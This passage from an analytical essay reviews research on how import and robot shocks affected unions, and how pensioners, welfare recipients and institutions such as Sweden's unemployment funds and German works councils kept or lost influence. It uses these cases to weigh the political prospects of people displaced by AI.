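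The local effect was much weaker in states with explicit legal protection against such firings, which supports the explanation that workers were afraid. This difference also suggests that law can protect workers' ability to organize when demand for labor falls, at least for people who still have an employer.

By contrast, Ahlquist and Downey (2019), in *Import Exposure and Unionization in the United States*, found that Chinese competition slightly reduced the unionized share of workers within manufacturing but raised it considerably in other industries. When factory workers lost jobs or pay, their spouses and children moved toward jobs in health care and education, where unions are stronger. Ahlquist and Downey calculate that imports prevented 26 percent of the fall in US union density that would otherwise have occurred.

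Both studies could be right. Charles and colleagues counted attempts to form unions, while Ahlquist and Downey counted members, and a woman who takes a job at an already unionized hospital becomes a member without any election. Charles and colleagues also compared smaller areas, using 722 local labor markets rather than the 50 states that Ahlquist and Downey used. If a laid-off family found work elsewhere in the same state, that would show up only in the state comparison.

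Ahlquist and Downey's findings are harder to reconcile with those of Becher and Stegmueller, who found that imports lowered union membership in whole districts. Different records may explain part of the disagreement. The union reports that Becher and Stegmueller used in their study of responsiveness leave out many teachers. If they also used those reports to study imports, they would have missed some of the members whom Ahlquist and Downey found moving into schools.

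This disagreement affects how we judge what imports did to workers' influence. A nurses' union may lobby for higher hospital budgets but have little interest in aid for furniture makers. Overall union density could stay steady while the people who lost the most had nobody to represent them. That would fit the fall in support for compensation that Becher and Stegmueller found.

### What did robots do to unions?

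Robots are a closer parallel to AI than imports are, because they replace labor inside the firm. Balcázar studied US congressional districts from 2004 to 2014. He predicted each district's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and from the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, in order to separate the effect of robots from that of other local problems.

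Balcázar found that one more robot per thousand workers made a member of Congress less likely to vote with the AFL-CIO. The 2022 draft puts the drop at two percentage points in its abstract and 1.3 in its introduction, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The same increase in robots reduced the number of union members by 2.6 percent, or about 700 people in a district, and lowered workers' campaign contributions by 3.6 percent. He found no effect on strikes. He also found no effect on public-sector unions, as one would expect if the cause was factory automation and not a wider change in politics.

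Balcázar then tested whether lost jobs or lost union members explained the change in votes. When he subtracted the part of the effect that could have come through employment, most of the effect remained. When he did the same for union membership, there was no longer clear evidence of an effect. Like Becher and Stegmueller, he concludes that weaker unions were an important way in which an economic shock affected Congress. But the share of workers in unions fell by only 0.07 percentage points, which seems too small to explain most of the shift in votes.

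Balcázar's explanation also applies only partly to AI. Like AI, robots can keep some of the work going during a strike, but he puts more emphasis on skilled workers, whom robots made more productive. These workers had more to lose from a stoppage and less to gain from a union that narrows pay differences, and the effects were larger where more workers were skilled. In his explanation, some workers left unions because employers needed those workers more. AI that also replaced skilled workers would weaken unions in a different way.

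*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018 and found that union density fell in regions more exposed to robots. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered density by about 34 percent of a standard deviation. Employment moved from strongly unionized industries to weakly unionized ones, while density did not clearly fall within the industries that adopted robots.

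Robots can reduce the share of a region's workers who belong to unions even if that share stays the same within each industry. Suppose half of the workers are in manufacturing, where 40 percent belong to unions, and half are in services, where 20 percent do. Overall, 30 percent are union members. If robots shrink manufacturing to 30 percent of jobs and services grow to 70 percent, the overall share falls to 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 26 percent.

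No European source reported union membership by region and industry for all of these countries, so Agnolin and colleagues estimated it. They used survey answers to predict how likely different types of people were to join a union, by age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region. They then used census data to find how many people of each type lived in each region. The results agree well with official records in the few countries that have them. But because the method draws on general patterns among similar workers, it may be better at detecting a change in the mix of industries than a loss of members within one industry in one region.

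In *Blame the Robots?* (2022), Haapanala, Parolin and Marx examined the same years in 18 European countries and the United States and found no meaningful effect of automation on union membership. Workers in occupations at high risk of automation were not significantly more likely than others to be union members in the first place. Teachers and health professionals were among the most likely to be members. Haapanala and colleagues estimate that membership would have fallen further if routine and industrial jobs had not declined.

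Haapanala and colleagues and Agnolin and colleagues disagree on the central question of which jobs replaced the lost ones. If people move from factories into schools and hospitals, unions may hold steady or grow, as Ahlquist and Downey found in the United States. If they move into restaurants, warehouses and delivery work, unions shrink. Agnolin and colleagues compared regions with more and fewer robots, which isolates the effect of robots better than comparing occupations across countries, so their estimate seems more convincing for regions where robots arrived. Haapanala and colleagues have the stronger point about national totals, where growth in unionized professions can offset losses in factories.

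Both averages may describe individual places poorly. Becher and Stegmueller found in *Machines Against Workers?* that the effect of robots on unionization varied significantly across 722 US labor markets. In their model, the outcome depends on whether robots destroy more jobs than they create and on how workers mobilize and bargain. Haapanala and colleagues, who did case studies of Germany, Finland and the United States, similarly conclude that the effect of new technology depends on a country's bargaining institutions, such as sector-wide agreements or works councils, and on the balance of power between managers and workers.

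### The economy still needed workers

All these shocks removed some jobs in some places, while employers elsewhere kept hiring. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that growth in other industries can more than make up for the jobs a technology destroys, as long as total spending in the economy holds up. In the late 1990s, productivity grew quickly as the internet spread, yet unemployment was low and ordinary workers' pay rose. Bivens and Zipperer infer that workers should worry more about employers' power than about the technology, though they allow that AI could be an exception.

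The studies of imports and robots can't test that exception, because other employers still needed workers, and this affected the results. The families in Ahlquist and Downey's study could join unions in hospitals and schools because those employers were short of staff. The workers in Agnolin and colleagues' study moved to other industries, though few of their new coworkers were union members. If AI could do most work in every industry, few people could make either move.

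Charles and colleagues found that workers whose own employers had no Chinese competitors became less willing to organize because other jobs nearby had become scarce. These spillovers would probably also grow with AI, which could make other jobs scarce everywhere at once.

Another limit is that comparing hard-hit districts with others leaves out anything that affected all of them, including changes in the national parties and in national unions' budgets. A union could also move money and staff from a healthy region to a struggling one, which would make the damage there look smaller. It could not do this if a shock hit every region.

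Workers displaced by imports were also a minority in most districts, so the China shock offers no evidence of how legislators would respond if a large share of voters in every district lost work for the same reason.

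## Which groups have had influence without work to withhold?

Retired people can't go on strike, yet American politicians of both parties compete for their votes and rarely dare to cut their pensions. Unemployed people and welfare recipients can't strike either, and they have usually had far less influence. None of these groups has much economic leverage, so comparing them helps show when organization is enough to give a group political influence.

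### The Townsend movement

In September 1933, Francis Townsend, a doctor in Long Beach, California, sent his local newspaper a plan for ending the Depression. The federal government would pay $200 a month to every American aged 60 or over, provided they gave up paid work and spent the money within the month. Supporters formed 8,000 clubs with two million members at their peak, according to UCI's *The Townsend Plan* (2024), which introduces an interview with Edwin Amenta, a sociologist who has studied the movement. About a tenth of the country's older people joined.

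Scholars at the time dismissed the plan. One opponent calculated that it would give half of the national income to one-eleventh of the population, according to History News Network's *Creating the “Senior Citizen” Political Identity*, an excerpt from a 2025 book by the historian Linda Gordon. But the movement funded itself without union dues or large gifts from the rich. About 300 recruiters earned a commission of one-fifth of what new members paid. Gordon calls the movement by far the largest of the 1930s, larger than union organizing and the protests of the unemployed combined. That seems doubtful, because unions gained several million members during the decade.

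Congress never enacted the Townsend plan, but it passed the Social Security Act in 1935. The Townsend movement made old age a pressing issue, though it didn't design the program. J. Douglas Brown, one of the specialists who drafted the old-age part of the law, recalled in *The Genesis of Social Security in America* that Townsend's supporters sent their representatives millions of postcards, some showing an old couple trudging to the poorhouse. Brown's small group had its own reason for wanting a national pension: the number of old people would keep rising relative to the number of workers.

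There is better evidence that the pension movement influenced other decisions. *Age for Leisure?*, a 2005 study by Amenta, Neal Caren and Sheera Joy Olasky, examined both a 1939 Senate vote on generous pensions and state spending on Old Age Assistance, then the main public support for older people. It found that the movement directly influenced the vote and the spending, even after accounting for public opinion. How much the movement achieved depended on political conditions, so the same amount of organizing could win more in one state than in another.

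Older people therefore won something by organizing when employers had little use for them. The Depression also allowed Townsend's allies to claim that retirement would open four million jobs for younger people, so older people were offering to give up work that many others wanted. If AI left few jobs for anyone, nobody would gain a job from someone else's retirement.

### How Social Security created a constituency

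Older Americans are now unusually active in politics, but in the 1950s, when Social Security paid small benefits to only some of them, they took part less than younger people did. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues that the program caused this change. *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the opening chapter of her book *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), describes a cycle in which benefits make older people more active, and their activity then protects the benefits.

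In *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens*, a short summary of her research, Campbell gives three ways this happened. Pensions gave people the income and free time to take part. They gave them an obvious stake in what the government did. And they turned people who had little in common except their age into a group that parties and organizations could appeal to. By the early 1980s, older Americans were voting, giving money and contacting officials more than younger people. When the Reagan administration tried in 1981 to cut benefits for early retirees and delay increases for inflation, older Americans flooded Congress with letters, and the proposals were soon dropped.

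The best evidence comes from poorer pensioners. Political activity usually rises with income. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, Campbell (2002) used a 1990 survey to test whether this was also true of activity concerning Social Security. The poorest two-fifths of older people got more than 80 percent of their income from the program, compared with 18 percent for the richest fifth. The higher their income, the less likely older people were to write to officials to complain about Social Security. Voting and giving money with the program in mind were most common at moderate incomes and less common among the affluent.

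The sample included only 235 older people, and few of them had written such a letter, so we can be more confident that the pattern exists than of how large it is. The pattern supports Campbell's claim that people become active when they depend heavily on a program. It can't show how much of the rise in older people's participation since the 1950s came from Social Security, because later generations of retirees were also better educated.

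Older people's modest incomes were less of a political handicap than they looked. Their families had about half the income of families headed by people aged 35 to 49, but their households were smaller, so income per person was 88 percent as high. They reported more than 12 hours of free time a day, compared with five for the younger group. Political parties contacted low-income pensioners as often as rich ones, which they didn't do with younger voters. Thousands of senior centers and meal programs also gave poorer pensioners places to hear political news. In a study from the 1960s, 68 percent of people active in clubs for the elderly thought older people should organize to demand their rights, compared with 39 percent of nonmembers. People who already thought so may have been more likely to join, however.

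Pensioners still vote in large numbers. Townhall's *The Election Is Over. Now the Real Work Starts* (2026), an opinion piece presenting the case of AARP, the largest American organization for older people, reports that voters aged 50 and over made up 60 percent of the electorate in the 2026 midterms. That figure includes many people who still have jobs. One example of how the parties treat older people is the 2025 tax law, which gives those aged 65 and over an extra deduction of up to $6,000 each, reduced at higher incomes, according to WTOP News' *Democrats say Social Security boss’ message pushed misleading statements* (2026).

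### How AARP pays for itself

AARP finances a large organization without relying on dues from wages. In 2023 it received $289 million in membership dues and $1,134 million in royalties, according to its financial statements. The royalties come from companies that pay to put AARP's name on insurance and other products. AARP has nearly 38 million members, so dues came to less than $8 per member, far less than a union would collect by charging 1 percent of wages.

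In 2024, the insurer UnitedHealthcare paid AARP just over $9 billion upfront to extend their agreement for 12 years, according to Axios' *UnitedHealth paid AARP $9B to sell Medicare products* (2025). That averages about $750 million a year. UnitedHealthcare pays because AARP can help it sell plans connected to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, to millions of customers. AARP's members have purchasing power that the insurer wants, even though they have no work to withhold from it.

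This income is a political liability because critics question whether AARP can lobby impartially about Medicare while it collects large sums from a company that sells to Medicare patients. AARP answers that a separately managed subsidiary handles the deal and has no say in AARP's policies. An association of people displaced by AI could copy the model, perhaps by negotiating discounts on insurance or AI services. The model would work only if members' public income was large enough to attract sellers.

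Cheap membership may also bring little commitment, since someone who joins for a hotel discount hasn't agreed to write to Congress. In *A New Chapter in Our Shared Story*, AARP's chief executive credits the group's staff and more than two million members with stopping a 2025 change that would have made Social Security services harder to reach. AARP has an interest in claiming the credit, but if the account is right, about one member in twenty took part, which is still a large number of people.

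AARP is now fighting a proposal that would make such pressure harder to apply. Social Security faces a funding shortfall, and the PROMISE Act would have an unelected board draft a plan to close it. AARP (2026) objects that this would limit scrutiny of possible cuts. The bill comes from senators of both parties, including the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Bill Cassidy (Bramwell, 2026, *AARP Issues Warning About Latest Social Security Bill*). Pensioners have the most influence when members of Congress expect voters to hold them responsible at the next election for supporting a cut.

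### Unemployed people and welfare recipients

Starting in 1930, Communist organizers set up Unemployed Councils in many American cities. Members crowded into relief offices to demand aid and carried evicted families' furniture back into their homes. In August 1931, Chicago police killed three men at an eviction protest, and the mayor temporarily halted evictions. Socialists and other radicals built rival groups, and in 1936 most of the movement united in the Workers' Alliance, which lobbied in Washington and represented people on federal work projects. The government still sharply cut the number of people on those projects in 1937.

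A movement of the unemployed has trouble keeping its members because those who find jobs have less time for meetings and less reason to attend. Pensioners, by contrast, usually remain pensioners for life. People displaced by AI for the long term would be more like pensioners in this respect, and a stable membership might be one of their few political advantages.

The National Welfare Rights Organization, which activists and welfare recipients formed in the mid-1960s, tried to build a lasting membership among some of the poorest Americans. Most members were Black mothers who received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main welfare program for families. Local groups went to welfare offices together to claim special grants for furniture and winter clothing that officials had rarely mentioned. This worked so well that several states replaced the special grants with flat payments,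 which left local groups with less to offer new members. The organization had just over 20,000 paying members at its peak in 1969, a tiny share of the people on welfare, and it closed in 1975.

The design of welfare also discouraged political activity. Campbell notes in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship* that recipients had to answer probing personal questions from caseworkers who seemed to have great discretion over their benefits. The experience left recipients less confident that the government would respond to them, and they took part in politics even less than their low incomes and education would predict.

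A means test, which limits a benefit to people with low incomes, doesn't always have this effect. *Electoral Effects of Social Policy* finds that Old Age Assistance, a means-tested program, mobilized older recipients. Some were Republicans, and in Republican-leaning counties their votes hurt President Roosevelt, whose administration had created the federal program. A government that pays people an income may therefore make them more politically active without winning their support.

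#### Does unemployment make people vote?

Studies of unemployment and turnout seem to contradict each other. Steven Rosenstone found in 1982 that Americans in economic trouble, including the unemployed, were less likely to vote. He argued that people struggling to get by have little time or attention left for politics. Barry Burden and Amber Wichowsky found in 2014 that turnout tends to be higher where unemployment is higher, and argued that a bad economy brings discontented voters to the polls.

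Both can be right, because most people in a place with high unemployment still have jobs. Suppose 60 percent of employed people vote and 45 percent of unemployed people do. If unemployment rises from 5 to 10 percent, and worry about the economy raises turnout among the employed to 62 percent, overall turnout rises slightly:

- Before: 0.95 × 60 + 0.05 × 45 = 59.25 percent
- After: 0.90 × 62 + 0.10 × 45 = 60.3 percent

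With the same voting rates and half of the population unemployed, turnout would be only 53.5 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a finding from ordinary recessions may not apply to mass displacement. In an ordinary recession, employed people who fear for their jobs can vote out a government that ignores unemployment. If most of them lost their jobs, election results would depend much more on whether people without work kept voting.

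### Does disruption work better than organization?

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who helped inspire the welfare rights movement, came to doubt that poor people should build membership organizations. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that the poor win concessions by disrupting institutions, through strikes, sit-ins and riots, when politicians are already insecure. In their view, organizers who turn to recruiting members and raising money calm the unrest that was producing results. These organizers also come to depend on officials and donors, who lose interest once the unrest ends.

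Piven and Cloward's account is still a theory of leverage, in which people with no role in important institutions can withhold little except public order. On this view, the unemployed who blocked evictions were doing something like striking, because landlords and mayors needed them to stay quiet. A review, *Frances Fox Piven, Challenging Authority*, notes that Piven later extended the argument back to the founding of the United States.

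The growth of welfare in the 1960s gives the argument some support. The number of people receiving Aid to Families with Dependent Children more than doubled between 1965 and 1972, during and after years of riots in American cities. Piven and Cloward saw the increase as the government's attempt to restore order. But lawyers from legal aid and civil rights groups also persuaded the Supreme Court to strike down rules that had kept many poor families off the rolls. Those cases took years of preparation and money for offices and salaries, which rioting could not provide.

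The sociologist William Gamson tested the wider claim in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), using 53 American protest groups that began between 1800 and 1945. Groups that used disruptive tactics were more successful than groups that didn't, which fits Piven and Cloward's view. But groups with formal structures and central leadership also did better than looser ones, which suggests that disruption and organization can help the same movement.

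The Townsend movement is harder for Piven and Cloward to explain. Its members mostly held meetings, sent postcards and backed candidates, yet they influenced pension policy. Piven and Cloward could reasonably reply that older people had allies and public sympathy that welfare recipients lacked, but they would then be conceding that a group can sometimes win without causing disorder.

Organization also matters after a group wins a concession, when opponents try to take it back. Congress cut welfare in 1996 and ended the legal entitlement to it, two decades after the National Welfare Rights Organization had closed. The unrest of the 1960s could not protect welfare by then, and recipients had no mass organization to resist the cuts. A strong one might not have saved welfare either, given how unpopular it was. Pensioners, who had AARP and high turnout, defeated most attempts to cut their benefits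 in the same period.

### Would pensioners' advantages hold for people displaced by AI?

Pensioners were better organized than the unemployed and people on welfare, and they had several other advantages. The last column of the table covers mass displacement, which nobody has observed, so its entries are judgments.

| Advantage | Pensioners | Unemployed people and welfare recipients | People displaced by AI |
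|---|---|---|---|
| A benefit that others see as earned | Yes, after decades of payroll taxes | Partly for unemployment insurance, rarely for welfare | Likely for former workers, doubtful for people who never had a job |
| Steady income | For life, with increases for inflation | Temporary, or subject to checks | Depends on the law |
| Free time | Plenty | Plenty for many of the unemployed, less for parents of young children | Plenty |
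| High turnout | Yes | No | Uncertain |
| A status that nearly everyone expects to reach | Yes | No | Only if displacement spreads widely |
| Workers who pay the taxes and expect the same benefit | Yes | Mostly no | Fewer and fewer |

Social Security's designers deliberately made the benefit look earned. Brown recalls that his group wanted workers to pay into the system and draw benefits from it "as a matter of right". The public generally thinks of it as insurance, even though taxes on today's workers pay for most of today's pensions. The first people displaced by AI could also claim to have earned their benefits, since they had paid taxes for years, but their grandchildren might never have paid tax on wages.

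Having earned a benefit may help a group gain influence without being essential. Neither Townsend's plan nor Old Age Assistance required earlier contributions, yet both had active supporters. But the Townsend movement did make a moral claim based on past contributions, as its members said that they had supported their children and that the young should now support them. People who had never worked could base a claim on citizenship or on care for their families, but they would have to persuade others to accept it.

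Pensioners have an unusually large group of allies because younger people expect to grow old. In a 2026 survey reported by Townhall, nine in ten older voters and 64 percent of voters under 50 said it was very or extremely important to protect Social Security from cuts. By contrast, few employed people expect to live on welfare. People who kept their jobs while AI displaced others would be more likely to become allies of the displaced if they expected to lose their own jobs next.

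The biggest difference between pensioners and people displaced by AI is who would pay for their benefits. Pensioners have kept benefits funded by workers, who accept the tax partly because they expect a pension themselves. If AI companies paid most of the tax, they would have no such reason to accept it. Displaced people could still outvote them, but pensioners' success is weak evidence that they would, because pensioners have never had to overcome opposition from taxpayers who mostly expected no pension. The Social Security shortfall will give a small preview of this conflict, because closing it will require higher taxes, lower benefits or more borrowing.

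### Work as a source of social ties

Free time doesn't by itself make people politically active. *Marienthal* (1933), by Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel, showed this in an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. In late 1931, about three-quarters of the families there had nobody in regular work. The village library lent about half as many books in 1931 as in 1929, although it had stopped charging. The Social Democratic party lost about a third of its local members, and subscriptions to its main newspaper fell by 60 percent, even though unemployed readers could get it at a lower price.

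Jahoda later argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a timetable, regular contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, a position in society and a reason to be active. Several of these help union organizers. They can find workers at the same gate every morning, and the workers already know whom they trust.

Poverty may also explain what happened in Marienthal. Benefits were meager and could run out, and some families could barely afford food. Richer people with secure pensions stay active after they leave work, so an adequate income may prevent much of the withdrawal. But unlike a 30-year-old who can't find a first job, pensioners leave work at an age when everyone expects it, often along with their friends, and there are already organizations they can join.

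A recent survey gives a rough idea of how much people today would miss the company of their coworkers. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Jacobs works at the University of Oxford and Google DeepMind, an AI company that supported the survey. He sorted workers by what mattered most to them about having a job. Among the 6,224 people he could classify, 23 percent put community first, meaning a sense of belonging or the chance to meet people. In the United States, 18 percent put community first and 38 percent put pay and benefits first. The community figures leave out people who valued their coworkers but valued something else more.

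Jacobs uses a simple model to show why replacing lost pay may not be enough. In it, the income a person would need in order to leave a job willingly is

T = M + (W − N) / α

M is current pay, W is the value of everything else the job provides, N is the value of what the person would have outside work instead, and α is the value of an extra dollar. Suppose someone earns $50,000 and thinks her coworkers' company is worth $6,000 a year more than the company she would have at home. She would need $56,000 a year to be as well off without the job. If she could find equally good company elsewhere, $50,000 would be enough.

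The survey suggests that many people think they could find community outside work. Workers who put community first wanted only slightly more money to quit than those who cared most about pay, and Jacobs thinks this may be because they could turn to friends, family or local groups. Of the workers who put community first, 51 percent said they would volunteer or care for others if they lost their role but kept an income. Among workers motivated mainly by pay, 79 percent said they would choose leisure or travel.

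These answers are encouraging for anyone who hopes to organize people without jobs, but they describe a hypothetical choice. Someone who leaves work while her friends keep their jobs is in a different position from someone whose whole town has lost its jobs. Jacobs also counts caring for relatives together with volunteering, but looking after a grandchild doesn't introduce people to many neighbors. Senior centers introduced many poorer pensioners to their neighbors, and governments funded many of the centers. People displaced by AI would need similar places to meet, preferably before they lost touch with former coworkers.

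## Do legal rights and seats at the table outlast labor's strength?

American pensioners can draw their benefits because the law entitles them to do so. Several European countries have also given workers' influence a legal basis, so it depends less on how many people pay union dues or whether they could win a strike. Sweden's Ghent system draws people into unions through subsidized unemployment insurance. Extension makes a collective agreement binding on employers who never signed it. In Germany, codetermination gives employees elected representatives who share some decisions with managers.

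Governments, employers and new machines have since strained all of these arrangements. The results give some idea of how long institutional rights last after labor loses the strength that won them.

### Sweden's unemployment funds

A Swede who joins an unemployment fund and loses her job gets 80 percent of her wage, up to a ceiling. She can join the fund without joining the union that runs it, but many Swedes wrongly believe they have to join both.

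In January 2007, Sweden's new center-right government raised the monthly fee at most union funds to between 330 and 365 kronor and abolished the tax relief on it. Members had been paying 54 to 63 kronor after tax relief, so the cost rose about sixfold, from roughly €6 to nearly €40. Union density fell from 77 percent in 2006 to 71 percent in 2008, and unions lost 245,000 members, about 8 percent of their membership. *The Decline in Swedish Union Density since 2007* (Kjellberg 2011) traces the last comparable loss to the unions' defeat in the general strike of 1909.

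Density had already fallen by two points over the previous two years, so the reform probably accounts for about four of the six points. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise, an employers' group, disputed that the reform was the whole explanation, arguing that people could give up the insurance and stay in the union, according to Eurofound, an EU research agency. But almost all blue-collar unions that had required their members to belong to the fund dropped the rule only after the losses began. Other causes, such as the spread of temporary jobs, changed too little in a year to explain such a sudden fall.

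From July 2008, the government also tied each fund's fee more closely to unemployment among its members, so insurance cost most in the occupations where people were most likely to need it. Union density had risen during the depression of the early 1990s as worried workers joined, but it didn't rise when unemployment jumped in 2009. A fund financed this way would become more expensive for its remaining contributors as AI displaced their colleagues.

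The government restored fees to roughly their old level in 2014, but blue-collar workers didn't come back. The union density percentages below are from Kjellberg and Nergaard (2022), *Union Density in Norway and Sweden*.

| Swedish employees | 2006 | 2008 | 2013 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar, private sector | 74 | 67 | 62 | 57 |
| Blue-collar, public sector | 87 | 83 | 79 | 72 |
| White-collar, private sector | 69 | 63 | 67 | 69 |
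| White-collar, public sector | 89 | 85 | 84 | 81 |

Higher fees can't explain all of this, because blue-collar density also fell in Norway, which has no Ghent system. But overall density fell by only two percentage points there between 2000 and 2020, compared with 12 in Sweden. The fees may have done lasting damage by weakening the habit of joining. Once fewer people in a workplace belong to the union, a new employee feels less pressure to sign up, whatever the fee.

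White-collar unions recovered in private firms partly by offering extra insurance for wages above the state ceiling. Only people who belonged to both the union and its fund could get it. In retail and wholesale trade, white-collar union density rose from 56 to 67 percent between 2008 and 2020. The equivalent blue-collar union also offered extra insurance, but the offer attracted few people because most members earned too little to benefit. This kind of insurance suits well-paid people who seldom lose their jobs, so it would be hard to copy for a population that had lost most of its work.

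### Agreements that cover non-members

Collective agreements cover 90 percent of Swedish employees, although Sweden has no law that extends them to employers who haven't signed. Its employers are so well organized that coverage has stayed high while union membership has fallen.

France relies more on the state. Few French employees belong to a union, but the labor ministry can extend an agreement to every firm in a sector, and agreements cover nearly the whole workforce. Someone at a company with no union still gets at least the sector's minimum pay. (Some recent proposals for sectoral bargaining in other countries follow a similar model.)

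Extension gives workers less reason to pay union dues, because they get the agreed terms without joining. Kjellberg thinks Swedish unions benefited from having neither extension nor a legal minimum wage, since either might have made unions look unnecessary. A right that protects everyone could therefore reduce membership, and with it the money and volunteers that unions use in politics.

French governments kept sector agreements but weakened what they guaranteed. Under a principle dating from 1950, a firm's agreement could improve on the sector's terms but not undercut them. *A Common Neoliberal Trajectory* (Baccaro and Howell, 2011) describes how laws from the early 1980s onward let firms negotiate exceptions. A 2004 law allowed exceptions on any subject unless legislation or a collective agreement ruled them out. The number of workers under firm-level agreements rose from about two million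 in 1983 to four million in 2002.

Many of these firms had no union to negotiate with, so the state let works council members, or a single employee authorized by a national union, sign agreements instead. When France introduced the 35-hour week, authorized employees signed 70 percent of the working-time agreements reached in 2001. By 2005, union delegates signed only half of all firm-level agreements. An employee who negotiates with her own boss without a union branch behind her is poorly placed to refuse what he proposes. Coverage statistics don't show this weakness, because her coworkers count as covered whatever she signs.

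### Works councils when robots arrive

German employees can elect a works council in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. If the council vetoes a dismissal, only a labor court can overrule it. The council also shares decisions on working hours and workplace monitoring with managers, who must consult it about new technology. It has no right to negotiate wages, though it can influence which pay grade an employee is placed in. Larger companies must also give employees seats on the supervisory board, which appoints the top managers.

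A council exists only if employees set one up. In 2015, 41 percent of German workers had one. The share was 9 percent in workplaces with 5 to 50 employees and 89 percent in those with more than 500.

In *Organized Labor Versus Robots* (2025), Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker tested whether works councils protect workers when robots arrive. They linked a survey of German workplaces to official employment records and identified plants that installed robots for the first time between 2015 and 2018. They matched 8,823 production workers at these plants with 8,898 workers at plants that had never used robots. Matched workers were the same in sex, broad occupation and industry, and whether they had a works council, and similar in pay and experience. All had been at their plants for at least two years before the robots arrived.

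The estimate compares two differences:

Effect of councils = (R₁ − N₁) − (R₀ − N₀)

R is the share of workers who stayed at their original plant if it adopted robots, and N is the share who stayed if it didn't. The subscript is 1 for plants with a council and 0 for plants without one. Plants with councils may keep their staff longer even without robots, so the researchers subtracted the share who stayed at similar plants without robots.

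Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at plants with a council and had no such effect at plants without one. This is a fairly large difference, since only about 12 percent of the workers left within three years. Older workers gained most. Without a council, robots made workers aged 55 or over about 3 percentage points less likely to have any job three years later. Councils also prevented pay cuts for workers in routine manual jobs, which raised their pay by about 3.5 percent relative to similar workers without a council.

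Findeisen and colleagues then divided the plants by how hard it was to hire locally, using the ratio of vacancies to job seekers in the occupations each plant employed. Councils made workers more likely to stay, but only where labor was plentiful. Where labor was scarce, plants with and without councils kept similar shares of their workers, because managers had good reason to keep them even without a council.

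This is some of the best evidence that legal rights can help workers who have little leverage, because the councils helped workers who were easy to replace. If the councils' legal powers had worked only when employers badly needed people, they should have helped workers who were hard to replace instead.

But these employers still needed some workers. The plants with councils kept their experienced staff and trained more of them. During the switch to robots, the share of employees in training was 14.5 percentage points higher than at similar plants without a council, up from a gap of about 5 points beforehand. After the robots arrived, output per worker was about 30 percent higher at plants with councils. These plant-level comparisons cover only about 200 observations each and don't establish cause. The councils influenced whom a plant kept and what it taught them while it still had useful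 work for them. When someone's job has disappeared, a court can delay the dismissal but can't give the employer a reason to create another job.

Workplaces with councils are usually larger and more productive, so something other than the councils could have protected their workers. The results held when the researchers controlled for plant size and for other investments made at the same time. But they cover only three years after the robots arrived, so they can't show what councils would do over decades of automation.

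### Who gets no protection?

Around the time they installed robots, plants with councils kept more of their staff but hired fewer new people than plants without councils. Total employment changed by about the same amount in both groups. Some of the jobs that councils protected for existing workers therefore seem to be ones that might otherwise have gone to new hires.

*Robots and Unions* (Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, 2022) found a similar pattern across 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. The study measured union density, not works councils, and compared groups by age, sex and education. Industry's share of the workforce generally rose in countries that added more robots. But where unions were strong and robots spread quickly, that share fell among the young and the less educated, and rose among people with degrees. Among workers under 35, the predicted share in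 industrial jobs was almost twice as high in countries with weak unions as in those with strong ones.

It isn't clear that the young workers ended up unemployed. The effect of robots on unemployment varied little by age, and less educated people had low, steady unemployment in strongly unionized countries. Many young people presumably stayed in education longer or found work in services, which were still hiring. The comparison is between whole countries, so it can't show that unions caused the pattern.

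AI could make this gap in protection more serious. In the American payroll data, young people's employment in exposed jobs fell short mainly because firms hired fewer of them, and a works council's veto over dismissals doesn't help someone no firm has hired. If employers shrank by not replacing people who left, every current employee could keep a job until retirement while the next generation had neither jobs nor councils. The law would still be in force, but it would cover fewer people each year.

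### Old institutions, new uses

Baccaro and Howell think rights can lose their value even when they remain law and still apply to the same people. In the 15 rich countries they examined between 1974 and 2005, union density fell by an average of 0.39 percentage points a year, and strikes declined nearly everywhere. Yet the countries came to differ slightly more in how centrally they bargained and how often their governments consulted unions.

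Baccaro and Howell argue that national institutions kept their form while their function changed. Their effects depended on the balance of power between workers and employers, and as that balance shifted toward employers, the same institutions gave employers more freedom over pay, hiring and the organization of work. Many scholars had taken lasting differences between countries as evidence that these institutions protect workers from shared economic pressures.

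In Germany, for example, sector-wide agreements increasingly contained "opening clauses", which let firms depart from the agreed terms. The share of workplaces using them rose from 22 percent in 1999–2000 to 75 percent in 2004–05. Works councils often agreed to worse terms in return for promises to protect jobs. Employers' associations also began to accept firms that didn't want to follow the agreed wages. By 2004, such firms made up half of the membership in Bavaria.

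Sweden returned to coordinated national bargaining in the late 1990s, after employers had abandoned it. But in the 2010 round, only 29 percent of private-sector employees got a general raise from the central agreement. For most others, the agreement set a sum of money and left local negotiators to divide it.

Italy shows most clearly why a right may need organization behind it. Under a 1993 agreement, national bargaining would keep pay in line with inflation, and unions gained a new right to bargain inside firms for a share of productivity gains. But unions had lost too many members to use that right widely. Firm-level bargaining rose briefly in the mid-1990s and then declined, and a larger share of income went to owners of capital.

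In *Trajectories of Neoliberal Transformation*, Baccaro and Howell (2017) extended this argument with detailed studies of five West European countries. They show convincingly that collective bargaining came to constrain employers less. Whether employers became freer overall is less clear, because they didn't measure employers' freedom directly across countries. Minimum wages, parental leave and protection from unfair dismissal also limit what employers can do, and many countries strengthened such laws in the same decades.

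The robot study also suggests that the works councils kept some real power after the unions had shrunk, so "empty" is too strong a word for them. The councils in the study prevented pay cuts for some of the most vulnerable workers, even though German union density had by then been below 20 percent for more than a decade. When councils accepted lower pay to save jobs, Baccaro and Howell concluded that they had come to serve the employer, but the saved jobs also mattered to the workers who held them.

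### Why did governments bargain with weak unions?

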